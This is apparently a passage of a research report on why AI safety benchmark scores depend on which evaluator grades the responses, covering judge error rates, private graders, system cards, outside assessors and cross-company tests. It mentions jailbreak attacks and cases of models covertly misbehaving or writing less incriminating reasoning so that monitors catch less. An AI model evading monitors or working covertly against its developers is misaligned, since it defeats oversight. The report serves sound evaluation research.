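| StrongREJECT | 45% | A specific and convincing answer, not a refusal | GPT-4o-mini |
| HarmEval | 35% | A response that raises ethical concern | GPT-4o-mini |
| HEx-PHI | 29% | A high degree of compliance that violates policy | GPT-4o-mini |
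| JailbreakBench | 12% | Specific harmful details | Llama-3-70B |

Three of the scorers use the same judge model, so the gap between 29% and 45% must come mostly from their instructions, scales and cutoffs. All five benchmarks use the same list of harms, taken from AI companies' usage policies, but they differ in what they count as a harmful response.

Across the whole study, changing the scorer moved a model's unsafe rate more than changing the prompts did. The typical standard deviation was 15.5 percentage points for scorers and 9.9 for prompts. The scorer mattered more for eight of the 13 models. Khan and Hadfield-Menell call the comparison suggestive because their sample was small.

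Much of the disagreement concerns partial answers. *MUSE* (2026), which describes a platform for safety testing, compared WildGuard with a judge from OpenAI's GPT family. The two agreed on 98.3% of 1,175 responses to plain requests. On a set where they disagreed mainly over partial answers framed as fiction or role-play, WildGuard flagged 59% of the responses. The judge flagged 35% if only full compliance counted and 69% if partial compliance did too. Its grades were the same in both cases, so the researchers' choice of cutoff nearly doubled the rate.

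The check for refusal phrases uses an even looser definition of success. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) compared this check with a trained classifier and with Qwen3-30B applying StrongREJECT's rubric. For attacks that send requests in less common languages, the success rates over 150 cases were 96.0%, 62.7% and 2.7%, respectively. They inspected 50 of the responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English.

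The rubric was not always the strictest of the three evaluators. For another type of attack, the trained classifier found no successes in 150 cases, while the rubric found 56. Nguyen and colleagues had no independent labels to check which was more accurate.

The evaluators in this study may not always have graded the same text. Many attacks produced several responses per request. The phrase check counted a success if any response passed, the classifier graded only the response that a separate model picked, and the rubric used the highest score. The reported gaps therefore reflect both the choice of evaluator and the way responses were selected. The records also don't fully specify which responses each procedure received.

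Human labels can help distinguish an evaluator's errors from differences in definition, but only if the labelers apply that evaluator's own definition. If WildGuard flags a response for expressing harmful intent and the labelers agree that it does, the flag is correct, even if the response wouldn't help anyone commit a crime. Biroli's audit can't fully distinguish errors from differences in definition because it used one definition of harm for both evaluators.

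### Why error rates don't carry over to new responses

Maple and colleagues report that MLCommons's private evaluator passed 16.4% of the hazardous responses in its human-labeled test set and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones. Those error rates cannot both hold in the benchmark itself, because the evaluator would then flag at least 37.9% of responses, and it labeled only 18.65% of responses under attack unsafe.

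The measured rate sets an upper limit on the false positive rate in the benchmark. If an evaluator flags harmful responses at least as often as harmless ones, the share of harmless responses it flags can't exceed the share it flags overall. The false positive rate on the benchmark's attacked prompts was therefore at most 18.65%, less than half the published figure.

Without an attack, the evaluator flagged 11.08% of responses to the same prompts as unsafe overall, so its false positive rate was at most 11.08%. For the plain prompts about violent crime, it flagged only three of the 192 responses, so the rate was at most 1.56%. The same evaluator had a false positive rate of 37.9% on a different set of responses.

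Plain refusals probably explain most of the difference. The evaluator first checks for a refusal, and a clear one counts as safe under MLCommons's rules, so these responses should cause few false positives. If three quarters of the benchmark's safe responses were clear refusals, and the rest were as hard to grade as those in the labeled set, the false positive rate would be about 9.5%. At that rate, if the evaluator still caught 83.6% of harmful responses, the true unsafe rate under attack would be about 12%.

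That 12% is only an illustration. The same calculation gives 22% with a false positive rate of zero and 5% with a rate of 15%. The labeled set also lacked examples of two attacks that MLCommons added later, and a single reviewer labeled most of it. MLCommons also used this set to choose the evaluator, which would tend to make the published error rates lower than the rates on new responses of the same kind. This makes it even more striking that the published rates don't fit the benchmark.

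The benchmark's main result could also be distorted if the evaluator's error rates differ between plain and attacked prompts. Maple and colleagues report that attacks raised the unsafe rate by 7.57 percentage points, from 11.08% to 18.65%. Suppose the evaluator wrongly flagged 2% of safe responses to plain prompts and 10% of safe responses to attacked prompts, and caught 83.6% of harmful responses in both cases. The true unsafe rates would then be 11.1% and 11.8%, and evaluator errors would account for nearly all of the reported increase. Maple and colleagues acknowledge that evaluator errors may vary between conditions and may not cancel when systems are compared.

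The HarmBench classifier's accuracy also depends on which responses it judges. It was right 88.3% of the time on the first of Mu's datasets, but *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) found accuracies as low as 45% for one group of responses and 58% for another. The study tested four evaluators against 6,642 human labels and concluded that on average they did only slightly better than chance.

The two results are compatible because the Munich and Mila team kept only responses that StrongREJECT's trained scorer had flagged. This filter removed most of the easy refusals and kept harmless responses that the scorer had wrongly flagged. People judged only 1,437 of the remaining responses, or 22%, to be harmful. For the main accuracy tests, the team used a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. The near-chance accuracy applies to these difficult cases, not to everything a model might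 write. Since the team labeled nothing that the scorer had passed, the study can't show how much harm the scorer missed.

Adding more evaluators doesn't reliably solve the problem, because a majority vote can average out independent errors but not shared ones. For several kinds of harmful request in the same study, the evaluators agreed almost unanimously, but people still disagreed with them. An evaluator usually mislabeled a response when all the others had.

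The team left hosted proprietary models out of the study, partly because submitting harmful queries for judgment often led to account suspensions. This suggests that at least some providers have suspended researchers for using their models to grade harmful content, not only for attacking those models.

### Which comparisons hold up?

The order of models is often more stable than their rates. Nguyen and colleagues tested three models with eight types of attack. Averaging their published results by model gives these success rates:

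| Evaluator | Llama 2-7B | Qwen3-8B | Vicuna-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 44.8% | 73.5% | 86.8% |
| Trained classifier | 14.8% | 17.8% | 27.5% |
| Qwen3-30B with StrongREJECT's rubric | 10.0% | 23.3% | 47.3% |

Llama 2 is the safest model and Vicuna the least safe under all three evaluators, but the size of the difference varies. Vicuna's rate is less than twice Llama 2's under the first two evaluators and almost five times as high under the third. A claim that one model is "twice as safe" as another would therefore depend on the evaluator.

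*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) found a similar pattern after varying only the judge's instructions. It used 12 different prompts to grade the same set of responses from six models. On average, switching from one prompt to another reversed the order of fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models. The safest and least safe models almost never changed rank, so most reversals were among the middle four.

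Those middle positions matter most when a paper claims a modest improvement over a competitor. In one defended condition, Zhang and colleagues found that attacks succeeded on 22% of requests to a Qwen model and 15% to a Gemma model when GPT-5-mini graded the responses. With WildGuard, the figures were 12% and 25%, which reversed the two models' ranking. A small Llama model was much less safe than either under both evaluators, at 67% and 72%.

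Khan and Hadfield-Menell also found that models near the top and bottom of the ranking held their positions better than those in the middle. One model trained for finance moved across a range of nine positions out of 13. However, their ranking test changed the prompts as well as the evaluators, so the instability can't be attributed entirely to the evaluators.

Rankings of attacks seem to depend more on the evaluator than rankings of models do, probably because each attack changes the responses in its own way. Of the eight types of attack that Nguyen and colleagues compared, one ranked first under two evaluators and last under the third. In an example from *A Coin Flip for Safety*, the attack with the highest success rate dropped to the lowest after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the share of its flagged responses that people had confirmed as harmful. This correction removes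 false alarms but doesn't add harmful responses that the evaluator missed, so even the corrected order is uncertain.

Biroli's study is mainly about the curve showing how the chance of at least one success grows with the number of attempts. Changing the evaluator can change the height of such a curve without changing its shape. Granite and HarmBench gave very different success rates, but the same mathematical form fitted the labels from each evaluator and from the two combined. With each set of labels, a curve fitted to at most 100 attempts predicted the results for up to 10,000 reasonably well. Biroli's conclusion that the curve is not a simple power law also holds with both evaluators.

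Which of Biroli's two main models looks safer depends on whether Granite or HarmBench is the evaluator. With Granite, the fitted curves imply that an attempt at a typical request succeeded 4.6% of the time against the smaller Qwen model and 1.2% against the larger one. With HarmBench, the figures were 0.15% and 0.23%. Biroli adjusted the strength of the attack separately for each model, so neither result shows which is safer in general.

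Changing the evaluator can also change the size of a measured improvement without reversing it. In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Llama Guard labeled 252 responses harmful before the new safety training and their replacements safe afterward. The DeepSeek-based judge rated 246 of the replacements safe, but in 100 of those cases it had also rated the original response safe. It therefore registered a change from harmful to safe in only 146 of the 252 cases, or 58%.

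## Which evaluators do laboratories use, and who else can run them?

AI companies publish safety scores for their models, but outsiders usually cannot run the evaluators that produced them. A few organizations get more access through agreements with companies. In November 2026, OpenAI chose four organizations for its latest program, none of which is a university.

### What system cards reveal about grading

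Companies publish most of their own safety results in system cards. The main tests of harmful responses in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) use conversations that represent difficult cases from real use. The score is the safe completion rate, the share of cases in which the model's response and actions comply with OpenAI's safety policies. OpenAI does not name the grader, reproduce its instructions or estimate its error rate alongside these results. Its warning that error rates on these tests don't represent ordinary use refers to the model's errors, not the grader's.

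OpenAI's grader is probably another AI system, because a copy of the company's evaluations hub describes an "autograder" that scored responses in an earlier set of tests. OpenAI changes its graders, policies and test sets over time, and advises readers not to compare scores from different cards. To track results over a longer period, an outsider would need the old responses and a single grader to score both old and new ones.

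Companies sometimes get their own figures wrong. OpenAI corrected GPT-6 Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of answers to health questions, nineteen days after publishing the card, because a misconfiguration had made them wrong. If the prompts, grader and responses are all private, only the company can find a mistake like that.

Anthropic ran its standard safety tests on Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. The model rarely refused harmless requests, but it gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests "somewhat more often" than recent Claude models. Anthropic's November card for Mythos 5.2 includes an automated audit of the model's behavior, and for some biology tests Anthropic relied on graders who were presumably human specialists. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes their assessment of reports that teams of experts wrote with the model's help. No report scored above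 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the graders thought the work would have taken 15 working days without the model. The graders judged how much the model could help, whereas an attack success rate measures how often it agrees to help.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has separate sections on how much dangerous use its safeguards cover and how well they withstand jailbreaks. A published score can convey little, as an older Google result shows. OECD's *Google’s Gemini 2.5 Flash AI Shows Safety Regression Before Kids Rollout* (2025) reports that, in Google's tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash produced 4.1% more unsafe text than its predecessor and 9.6% more unsafe image captions. Google scored these tests automatically, without human review. The text figure is ambiguous without the starting rate. If the predecessor's rate was 10%, the new rate could be 10.4% or 14.1%, depending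 on whether 4.1% is a relative or percentage-point increase.

A published score puts an upper limit on the grader's false positive rate, but not on the share of harmful responses it missed. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in its cybersecurity jailbreak tests, so it failed the other 8.5%. By the same reasoning as for MLCommons's evaluator, the grader's false positive rate on these responses is at most 8.5%. But if the grader raised no false alarms and caught only half of the harmful responses, the true failure rate would be 17%.

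Unequal error rates may have affected one of OpenAI's comparisons between models. In a simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehavior as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, and was less likely to include incriminating information in its written reasoning. If the monitor relied on that reasoning, it may have caught a smaller share of Astra's misbehavior. Suppose Sol misbehaved 100 times and the monitor caught 90%, while Astra misbehaved 75 times and the monitor caught 60%. Astra would get half as many flags, 45 instead of 90, but would have misbehaved only a quarter less often. OpenAI acknowledges in general terms that readers should take monitoring limitations into account. Somebody would have to read a sample of unflagged tasks from both models to check this comparison.

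### Testing a model alone or behind its classifiers

The product that people use is a model with several layers of protection. OpenAI lists three: the model's own refusals, safety classifiers that check the traffic, and detection of misuse afterward. A company can switch the classifiers off and test the model alone, but a university with an ordinary account can usually test only the whole product.

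If a share r of attacks would succeed against the model alone, and the classifiers block a share b of those, the success rate against the product is

r × (1 − b)

If a model fails 8.5% of the time and its classifiers stop 90% of those failures, the product fails 0.85% of the time. A model that fails 85% of the time gives the same product failure rate if its classifiers stop 99% of the failures. An outsider who sees only the product cannot tell the two apart, though the second model would be far more dangerous if someone stole the weights or found a way around the classifiers.

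OpenAI ran GPT-6 Astra's main safety and jailbreak tests without the classifiers it uses in production, but it kept the protections for users under 18 when it tested how the model treats teenagers. Readers therefore have to check the setup of each test, even within one card.

SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, received several versions of GPT-6.2 Astra for testing on October 26, 2026, about three weeks before the model's public release. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the versions had the same weights but different safeguards. One had no biological safeguards, one had its classifiers disabled, and others had full production safeguards.

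An early version of OpenAI's model with the classifiers disabled rarely refused a set of requests for help with evading biological screening. The production versions refused all of them, so testing only those versions would not have revealed the problem. After SecureBio reported it, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request even without the classifiers.

Anthropic sells one model under two names. Claude Fable 5.2 is open to everyone and has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, while Claude Mythos 5.2 has more permissive safeguards. Organizations can apply for Mythos through Anthropic's verification programs in those two fields, according to *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). A university biology department might qualify, but a group that studies how models respond to requests for hate speech would have no obvious reason to join either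 program.

The instructions that a company adds to each conversation can also change the result. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 handled harmful requests better on its website, claude.ai, where standing safety instructions accompany the user's message. Researchers who use the API without those instructions are testing a slightly different system from the one the website's users get.

Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes content filters that work independently of the Gemini model. Customers choose how readily the filters block each type of harm. Google warns that the filters sometimes block harmless content and miss harmful content. Two universities could test the same Gemini model, grade the responses with the same evaluator and still report different results because one had chosen a stricter filter.

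A researcher's account may also affect the test. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse a broader range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. A lab that sends thousands of jailbreaks from one account might well get flagged. It would then see more cautious behavior from the model than most users do, and its results would look better than OpenAI's for a reason unrelated to the grader.

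Companies do publish some figures about their deployed classifiers. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that an update cut biology-related "fallbacks" to a weaker model by about 85%. This is good news for biologists, but it isn't a false positive rate. If 900 of every 1,000 fallbacks before the update were false alarms, the update could have removed 850 false alarms and no correct fallbacks. If only 500 were false alarms, it must have let through at least 350 requests that the old classifier had correctly flagged. Anthropic describes the change as a substantial reduction in false positives, which fits the first case better, but the 85% figure alone is compatible with both.

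### AILuminate's partly public benchmark

MLCommons runs AILuminate, a family of safety benchmarks that is more open than a company's internal tests but less open than HarmBench. The standard benchmark has more than 24,000 prompts in each supported language. Maple and colleagues explain that MLCommons publishes some of these prompts as a practice set and keeps the rest for official tests. A tuned group of safety models grades the responses, and each system gets an overall grade and one for each type of hazard.

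A university can download the practice prompts, collect a model's responses and grade them with Llama Guard or any other evaluator it can access. The result will not be an AILuminate grade, because both the prompts and the evaluator differ from the official ones. If the university's figure is higher than MLCommons's, the university can't tell whether the prompts or the evaluator made it higher.

MLCommons discloses less about its jailbreak benchmark. It withholds the attack prompts, their templates and the code that produces them, as well as the evaluator's component models and instructions. All eight systems in the published results have open weights, so an outside group with enough hardware could collect new responses from all of them if it had the attack prompts. It could then grade those responses with a public evaluator and see how far the published results depend on MLCommons's private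 one.

For now, MLCommons reserves the underlying evidence for "authorized auditors and trusted researchers". It also consulted industry partners and other interested parties before deciding what to publish, which gives companies some influence over what the public can check. Maple and colleagues still disclosed, however, that they left one of their 12 attacks out of the results because the evaluator could not handle it.

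Universities take part in this benchmark. The first author works at MLCommons and the University of Warwick, and the listed affiliations include New York University, Polytechnique Montréal and Clarkson University alongside Microsoft, NVIDIA and Google DeepMind. Coauthors can't necessarily run the private evaluator, but joining the consortium's work is at least a plausible way for academics to gain access, and it doesn't require an invitation from the company whose model they want to test.

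### Outside assessors at OpenAI and Anthropic

Anthropic pledged in 2026 to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a similar promise on September 12. On November 16, OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations: Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior; Goodfire, a company that studies how models work internally; METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do; and Transluce, a nonprofit that builds tools for examining AI systems.

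The evaluators will see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, training data, test data and monitoring systems. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of partners but argues that their access falls short of the employee-level access Altman promised. He reports that former OpenAI safety researchers found the conditions unacceptable.

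Six people from Apollo will work at OpenAI for four months. They will examine whether a model could covertly work against its developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. Their access includes the monitoring systems and the behavior those systems flagged. Apollo could learn from the flagged cases how many flags are false alarms, but it would also need unflagged cases to learn how much the monitors miss.

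In its first assessment, METR looks for misbehavior in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from scores on its attempts at tasks. OpenAI's plan lets METR sample both the model's attempts and the monitoring records, so METR could look for failures the monitors missed. METR also sets its own priorities within the agreed limits. This access and freedom make it better placed than any university to estimate an OpenAI monitor's error rates, although the agreement concerns misbehavior by AI agents and does not mention the grader for harmful chat responses.

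Goodfire's arrangement is closer to consulting. Its researchers will help monitor and debug training, and their findings are mainly for OpenAI's staff, though Goodfire plans to publish some of what it learns.

Apollo has described its publication terms with OpenAI in unusual detail. It will publish two reports, including their methods, conclusions and limitations. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence for a conclusion, but may not ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo may explain how a removal affects the conclusions. It cannot publish something it learned only by talking to OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm a point, Apollo may say so.

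These terms protect Apollo's right to report unfavorable results better than they protect readers' ability to check them. For instance, Apollo could report that a monitor misses 30% of serious misbehavior, but if OpenAI had the test cases removed, no outsider could recalculate that figure.

METR has also studied Anthropic, and Mowshowitz cites its estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside the company by a factor of about 1.9, possibly as much as 3. Outsiders could hardly have measured that themselves, but the estimate does not measure how accurately Anthropic grades harmful responses.

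Governments have their own testers, whose access can also be uncertain. In September 2026, the White House reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give their newest models (Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna) to the UK's AI Security Institute until US authorities had tested them. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) attributes the report to *Politico*, which cited unnamed sources. A senior US official told *Politico* that this was the policy for every new frontier model. Neither company responded when Kelly asked for confirmation.

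The request does not seem to have ended the institute's work with either company's models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card*, first published on September 3, lists two evaluations by the institute in its contents, and Mowshowitz's review of Anthropic's November card has a section on the institute's tests of Mythos 5.2. The reported hold may only have delayed the institute's testing of the September models. Still, a tester that loses access until after a release can't do what SecureBio did and help fix a model before the public gets it.

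SecureBio and OpenAI's four assessors are all specialist organizations with staff who can work full-time on a company's schedule. SecureBio delivered preliminary findings within four days of getting access and a final report two weeks later. A university group that has to arrange ethics approval, contracts and student time would struggle to work that quickly. Academics may still contribute through one of these organizations, but they would work under its agreement with the company and might not be free to publish on their own.

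### Could companies publish error rates without the rest?

MLCommons worries that developers would tune their systems to its evaluator, which is a good reason to hide the component models and instructions. But the two error rates it has published reveal very little about how the evaluator classifies responses. A sample of labeled responses would reveal more, because a developer could train a model to imitate the ones labeled safe. Labels for responses to the public practice prompts would be less risky, since developers can already tune their systems on those prompts.

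The argument for keeping a grader private is weaker when a company grades its own models. The company has the strongest interest in a good score and is most able to game the grader, which it already has, so withholding it from outsiders doesn't prevent that gaming. Secrecy can still keep test prompts from spreading online and ending up in training data, but that is no reason to withhold the grader's error rates.

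Misuse is a better reason to withhold the responses themselves. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak set covers biology, violence and cybersecurity, and a response that the grader correctly labeled harmful might contain usable instructions. A company could leave the most dangerous topics out of a public sample, but the remaining labels might then misrepresent the grader's accuracy on the topics that matter most. Publishing an overall error rate does not create this danger if the grader is used only in research. For a classifier that protects a live product, detailed miss rates by topic could help attackers choose what to target. A company could publish the overall rates and share the details with vetted testers.

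Test conversations taken from real use, as in OpenAI's main safety tests, raise privacy concerns. People who asked a chatbot about suicide or an eating disorder did not expect researchers elsewhere to read their conversations. Publishing the error rates would not expose any of them. A company could also rewrite some conversations to remove personal details, but the rewritten versions might be easier to grade than the originals. OpenAI's fixed jailbreak tests don't raise these privacy concerns, because AI models wrote the attacks.

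OpenAI has already published this kind of information about two guard models that anyone can download for free. *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports how well they classify content, with sections on their limitations and their performance in different languages. To do the same for an internal grader, people would have to label a sample of responses from the tests it grades, since error rates measured on other responses may not apply. At the price the StrongREJECT team paid its labelers, 1,500 labels would cost less than $3,000. Specialists in biology or cybersecurity would charge considerably more, but the cost would still be small for a company that can afford to train these models.

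## Do laboratory and university findings differ because of access terms?

Nobody has shown that they do. For access terms to make the findings of AI companies and universities differ through the choice of evaluator, four things would have to be true:

1. The terms keep universities from using some evaluators.
2. University researchers therefore use different evaluators from the ones they would otherwise choose.
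3. Those evaluators make different errors.
4. The errors push published university results in a consistent direction.

Universities certainly cannot run some evaluators, because companies such as OpenAI keep their graders private. Evaluators also make very different errors, as Biroli's two classifiers did on the same responses. The evidence that access terms change which evaluators researchers choose is much weaker. The best example is JailbreakBench, whose developers chose a downloadable judge partly because of GPT-4's price. The evidence that laboratory and university findings differ in a consistent direction is weakest of all, because in the few cases where a developer and an outsider tested the same model, too many other things also differed.

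### Separating the evaluator from everything else

Suppose a laboratory reports that its model gives harmful responses to 4% of attacks, and a university reports 22% for the same model. The two teams probably used different prompts, attacks and safeguards, so it is unclear how much of the 18-point gap is due to their evaluators.

Let L be the laboratory's evaluator and U the university's, and let R_L and R_U be the responses that each team collected. L(R_U) is then the rate that the laboratory's evaluator would report for the university's responses. The gap splits into two parts:

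L(R_L) − U(R_U) = [L(R_L) − L(R_U)] + [L(R_U) − U(R_U)]

The left-hand bracket is the response effect. The evaluator stays fixed while the responses change, so this effect includes differences in the model version, the safeguards, the prompts and the attacker's effort. The right-hand bracket is the evaluator effect, because only the evaluator changes.

These invented numbers show how the calculation works:

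| | Graded by the laboratory's evaluator | Graded by the university's evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory's responses | 4% | 6% |
| University's responses | 15% | 22% |

In this example, the response effect is 4 − 15 = −11 percentage points and the evaluator effect is 15 − 22 = −7 points, which add up to the gap of −18 points.

Readers normally see only the 4% and the 22%. Getting the 15% requires the laboratory's cooperation, because someone has to run its private evaluator on the university's responses. If the university used a downloadable evaluator, the laboratory could get the 6% by itself by running that evaluator on its own responses.

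The 6% matters because the effect of switching evaluators depends on which responses they grade. On the laboratory's responses, switching changes the rate by only two points. This could happen if most of the laboratory's responses were plain refusals, which both evaluators grade correctly, while the university's attacks produced more partial answers.

Access terms explain all seven points if the university would have used the laboratory's evaluator had it been available, but none if the university would have chosen its own anyway, perhaps because its own was more accurate. Access terms can also contribute to the response effect, because outsiders usually have to test a hosted model with its safety classifiers switched on.

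Converting published scores to a common scale does not make the original test procedures equivalent, as *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) cautions. The paper converted scores for ten models, using system cards, independent benchmarks and other public documents, and had to estimate 13 of the 70 underlying values.

### DeepSeek-R1: 100% or 10.7%?

The Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a downloadable reasoning model, in January 2025. Within weeks, researchers from Cisco and the University of Pennsylvania reported jailbreaking it on all 50 prompts they took from HarmBench. DeepSeek later published its own HarmBench results in the safety appendix to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). The appendix gives the share of safe responses, which the table converts to the share of harmful ones.

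| | DeepSeek | Cisco and University of Pennsylvania |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 |
| Deployed safeguards | Tested with and without DeepSeek's risk control system | Not stated |
| Prompts | HarmBench, including requests for copyrighted text | 50 random HarmBench prompts in six categories |
| Attack effort | No jailbreak described for this test | Automated search for a jailbreak for each prompt |
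| Definition of harm | HarmBench's method, with a different grader; blocked requests count as safe | An affirmative answer to a harmful request |
| Evaluator | GPT-4o | Automatic refusal detection with human checks |
| Harmful rate | 10.7% with risk control, 65.0% without | 100% |

DeepSeek's safeguards account for most of the gap between 10.7% and 100%. Its official service compares each user request with a list of keywords. If a keyword matches, DeepSeek-V3, another of the company's models, reviews the conversation against 11 safety standards, and the service can then retract it. Without this system, the harmful rate rises by 54 points.

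The safeguards also change how DeepSeek-R1 compares with its rivals. In DeepSeek's tests, OpenAI's o1, with OpenAI's own safeguards in place, gave harmful responses 16% of the time, more than R1 with risk control but far less than R1 without it. In the outside test, according to SecurityWeek, the attacks succeeded 26% of the time against o1 and 36% to 96% of the time against the other models, excluding R1.

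Another 35 points separate DeepSeek's 65% from the outside team's 100%. The small sample does not explain this gap, because 50 successes on 50 prompts would be very unlikely if the true rate were below about 93%. Attack effort could explain it, since Cisco counts a prompt as a success if the search finds any jailbreak for it. If each attempt had an independent 65% chance of success, five attempts would succeed at least once on 99.5% of prompts. This is only a rough illustration, because real prompts vary in difficulty and successive attempts are not independent, but it shows that the remaining gap could arise even if both teams had used the same evaluator.

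Experiments on other models confirm that the number of attempts can matter this much. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B without any jailbreak, and none succeeded. When they asked for 100 responses to each request, their Qwen3 judge rated at least one response as a success for half of the requests. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack had a success rate of 89% with 392 responses per prompt, while a competing attack had a success rate of 31% with one response per prompt.

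Results can also depend on whether testers persist over several turns. *Proprietary Problems* (Conley and Chang, 2026) tested closed models with single prompts and with multi-turn conversations, and the two methods ranked the models differently.

The harmful rate also depends on whether the evaluated text includes the model's reasoning. R1 writes out its reasoning before it answers. When DeepSeek hid that reasoning, the harmful rate without risk control fell from 65% to 42%. Two teams could therefore use the same model and evaluator but report rates 23 points apart because only one included the reasoning.

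Differences between the evaluators may explain some of the remaining gap, but neither team reports grading the other's responses. The outside team's refusal detection may have counted some useless answers as successes, although the human checks should have caught some of them. DeepSeek's test also included requests for song lyrics, which R1 often fulfilled, but this raised DeepSeek's figure and so cannot explain why the outside figure was higher.

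There is no sign that access terms determined either team's choice of evaluator. DeepSeek could have used a free evaluator based on Llama 2 13B, but switched to GPT-4o because it found the smaller model's verdicts unreliable. GPT-4o is a paid hosted model that universities can also use. DeepSeek had trouble reaching OpenAI's o1 from mainland China and copied o1's capability scores from OpenAI's reports, but it still ran o1 on HarmBench and used GPT-4o, also an OpenAI model, as its judge.

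Some outside findings match DeepSeek's own. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025), a university evaluation, found some evidence that R1 was substantially less safe than DeepSeek-V3. In DeepSeek's own results without risk control, R1 also had a higher harmful rate than V3 (65% versus 33%). In another outside test, *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* (2025), R1 gave about ten times as many unsafe responses as OpenAI's o3-mini.

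### When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their internal safety tests on each other's public models. No university took part, and both companies had their own graders. The exercise shows that results can differ even when neither tester has to rely on a downloadable evaluator.

Anthropic and OpenAI both found OpenAI's o3 more robust than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, but they reached different conclusions about o4-mini, a smaller reasoning model. The table combines OpenAI's account (2025) with a summary of Anthropic's findings in Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025).

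| | OpenAI's test | Anthropic's test |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | o4-mini, then in use in ChatGPT | Public version of o4-mini |
| Deployed safeguards | Not stated for OpenAI's own models | Some external safeguards relaxed |
| Prompts | 60 questions on topics OpenAI prohibits | Simulated scenarios |
| Attack effort | About 20 variations of each question | Not stated |
| Definition of harm | High "badness" score on a version of StrongREJECT | Willingness to cooperate with misuse |
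| Evaluator | OpenAI's automatic grader | Anthropic's internal evaluation |
| Finding | Generally robust | More willing than o3 to cooperate with misuse |

These findings are compatible, because a model can resist fixed jailbreaks and still go along with a harmful plan in a longer scenario. The prompts, the definition of harm and the evaluator all changed, so the comparison cannot isolate the evaluator's effect.

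When OpenAI tested Anthropic's models, Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini on the jailbreak test. After reading many of the apparent failures, OpenAI's researchers concluded that their own grader's errors caused most of the difference. The grader made mistakes on every model, but more often on the two Claude models.

The grader was especially unreliable on answers that declined a request indirectly. One prompt asked how a landlord could hide discrimination against families and disabled people. Sonnet 4 refused outright, and the grader marked that as safe. Opus 4 ignored the request to hide anything and listed legal screening criteria, such as credit and rental history, and the grader marked that as a failure.

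The scoring method could magnify such mistakes. OpenAI measured how well each model resisted the most harmful tenth of the jailbreak attempts. If that means the worst two of 20 responses to each question, one harmless response wrongly given the worst possible grade would halve an otherwise perfect score for that question.

Using the same evaluator, L, for both companies' models did not make the comparison fair. The evaluator effect in the decomposition would be zero, but L's uneven errors would still distort the response effect, even if its overall accuracy were the same for both companies. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems each produce harmful responses half the time and a judge is 80% accurate on both. The judge's labels give harmful-response rates of 46% for the first system and 60% for the second, because it flags 76% of the first system's harmful responses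 and 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

In an earlier reported case, two judges, one based on rules and one on GPT-4, often misclassified a safe habit of Claude 2.1 as harmful but rarely did so with other models. A grader developed on one company's models may similarly fail to recognize another company's way of refusing. That failure would result from how the developers tested the grader, not from who could get access to it.

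OpenAI describes its grading errors but does not give a count. Its reviewers may have read few of the responses that the grader marked as safe, and checking more might have changed the comparison again.

Anthropic and OpenAI did have a dispute over access terms. According to Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems*, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to its tools in the same month the results came out. OpenAI's programmers had allegedly broken Anthropic's terms by using Claude while building new GPT models. The dispute concerned model development, though, and had no apparent connection to the grading errors.

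### Incentives, topics and unpublished results

Companies have commercial reasons to publish favorable results. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) points out that the industry funds much of the research and controls data that regulators and independent scientists would need to judge its products. Even with an accurate grader, a company could give a misleading impression by choosing which tests to publish.

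Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, compared what developers and outsiders reported about seven topics, including bias, sensitive content and environmental costs. They examined 186 reports that developers had published with new models and 248 later sources, most of them by outsiders. On a scale from 0 for no evaluation to 3 for a detailed one, developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations averaged 2.64.

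Part of that difference probably comes from how the researchers found their sources. They searched for outside studies by topic, so those studies had usually evaluated the topic in some detail. They included a developer's report because it accompanied a model, and gave it a zero for every topic it skipped. The scores also measure how detailed the reporting is, not whether developers and outsiders obtained different results.

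Whether an organization released the model or evaluated it from outside mattered more than whether it was a university or a company. Universities' reports on their own models averaged 0.77, compared with 0.56 for companies, and both are far below the average for outside evaluations. A university that releases a model may therefore report on it more like a company than like an independent tester.

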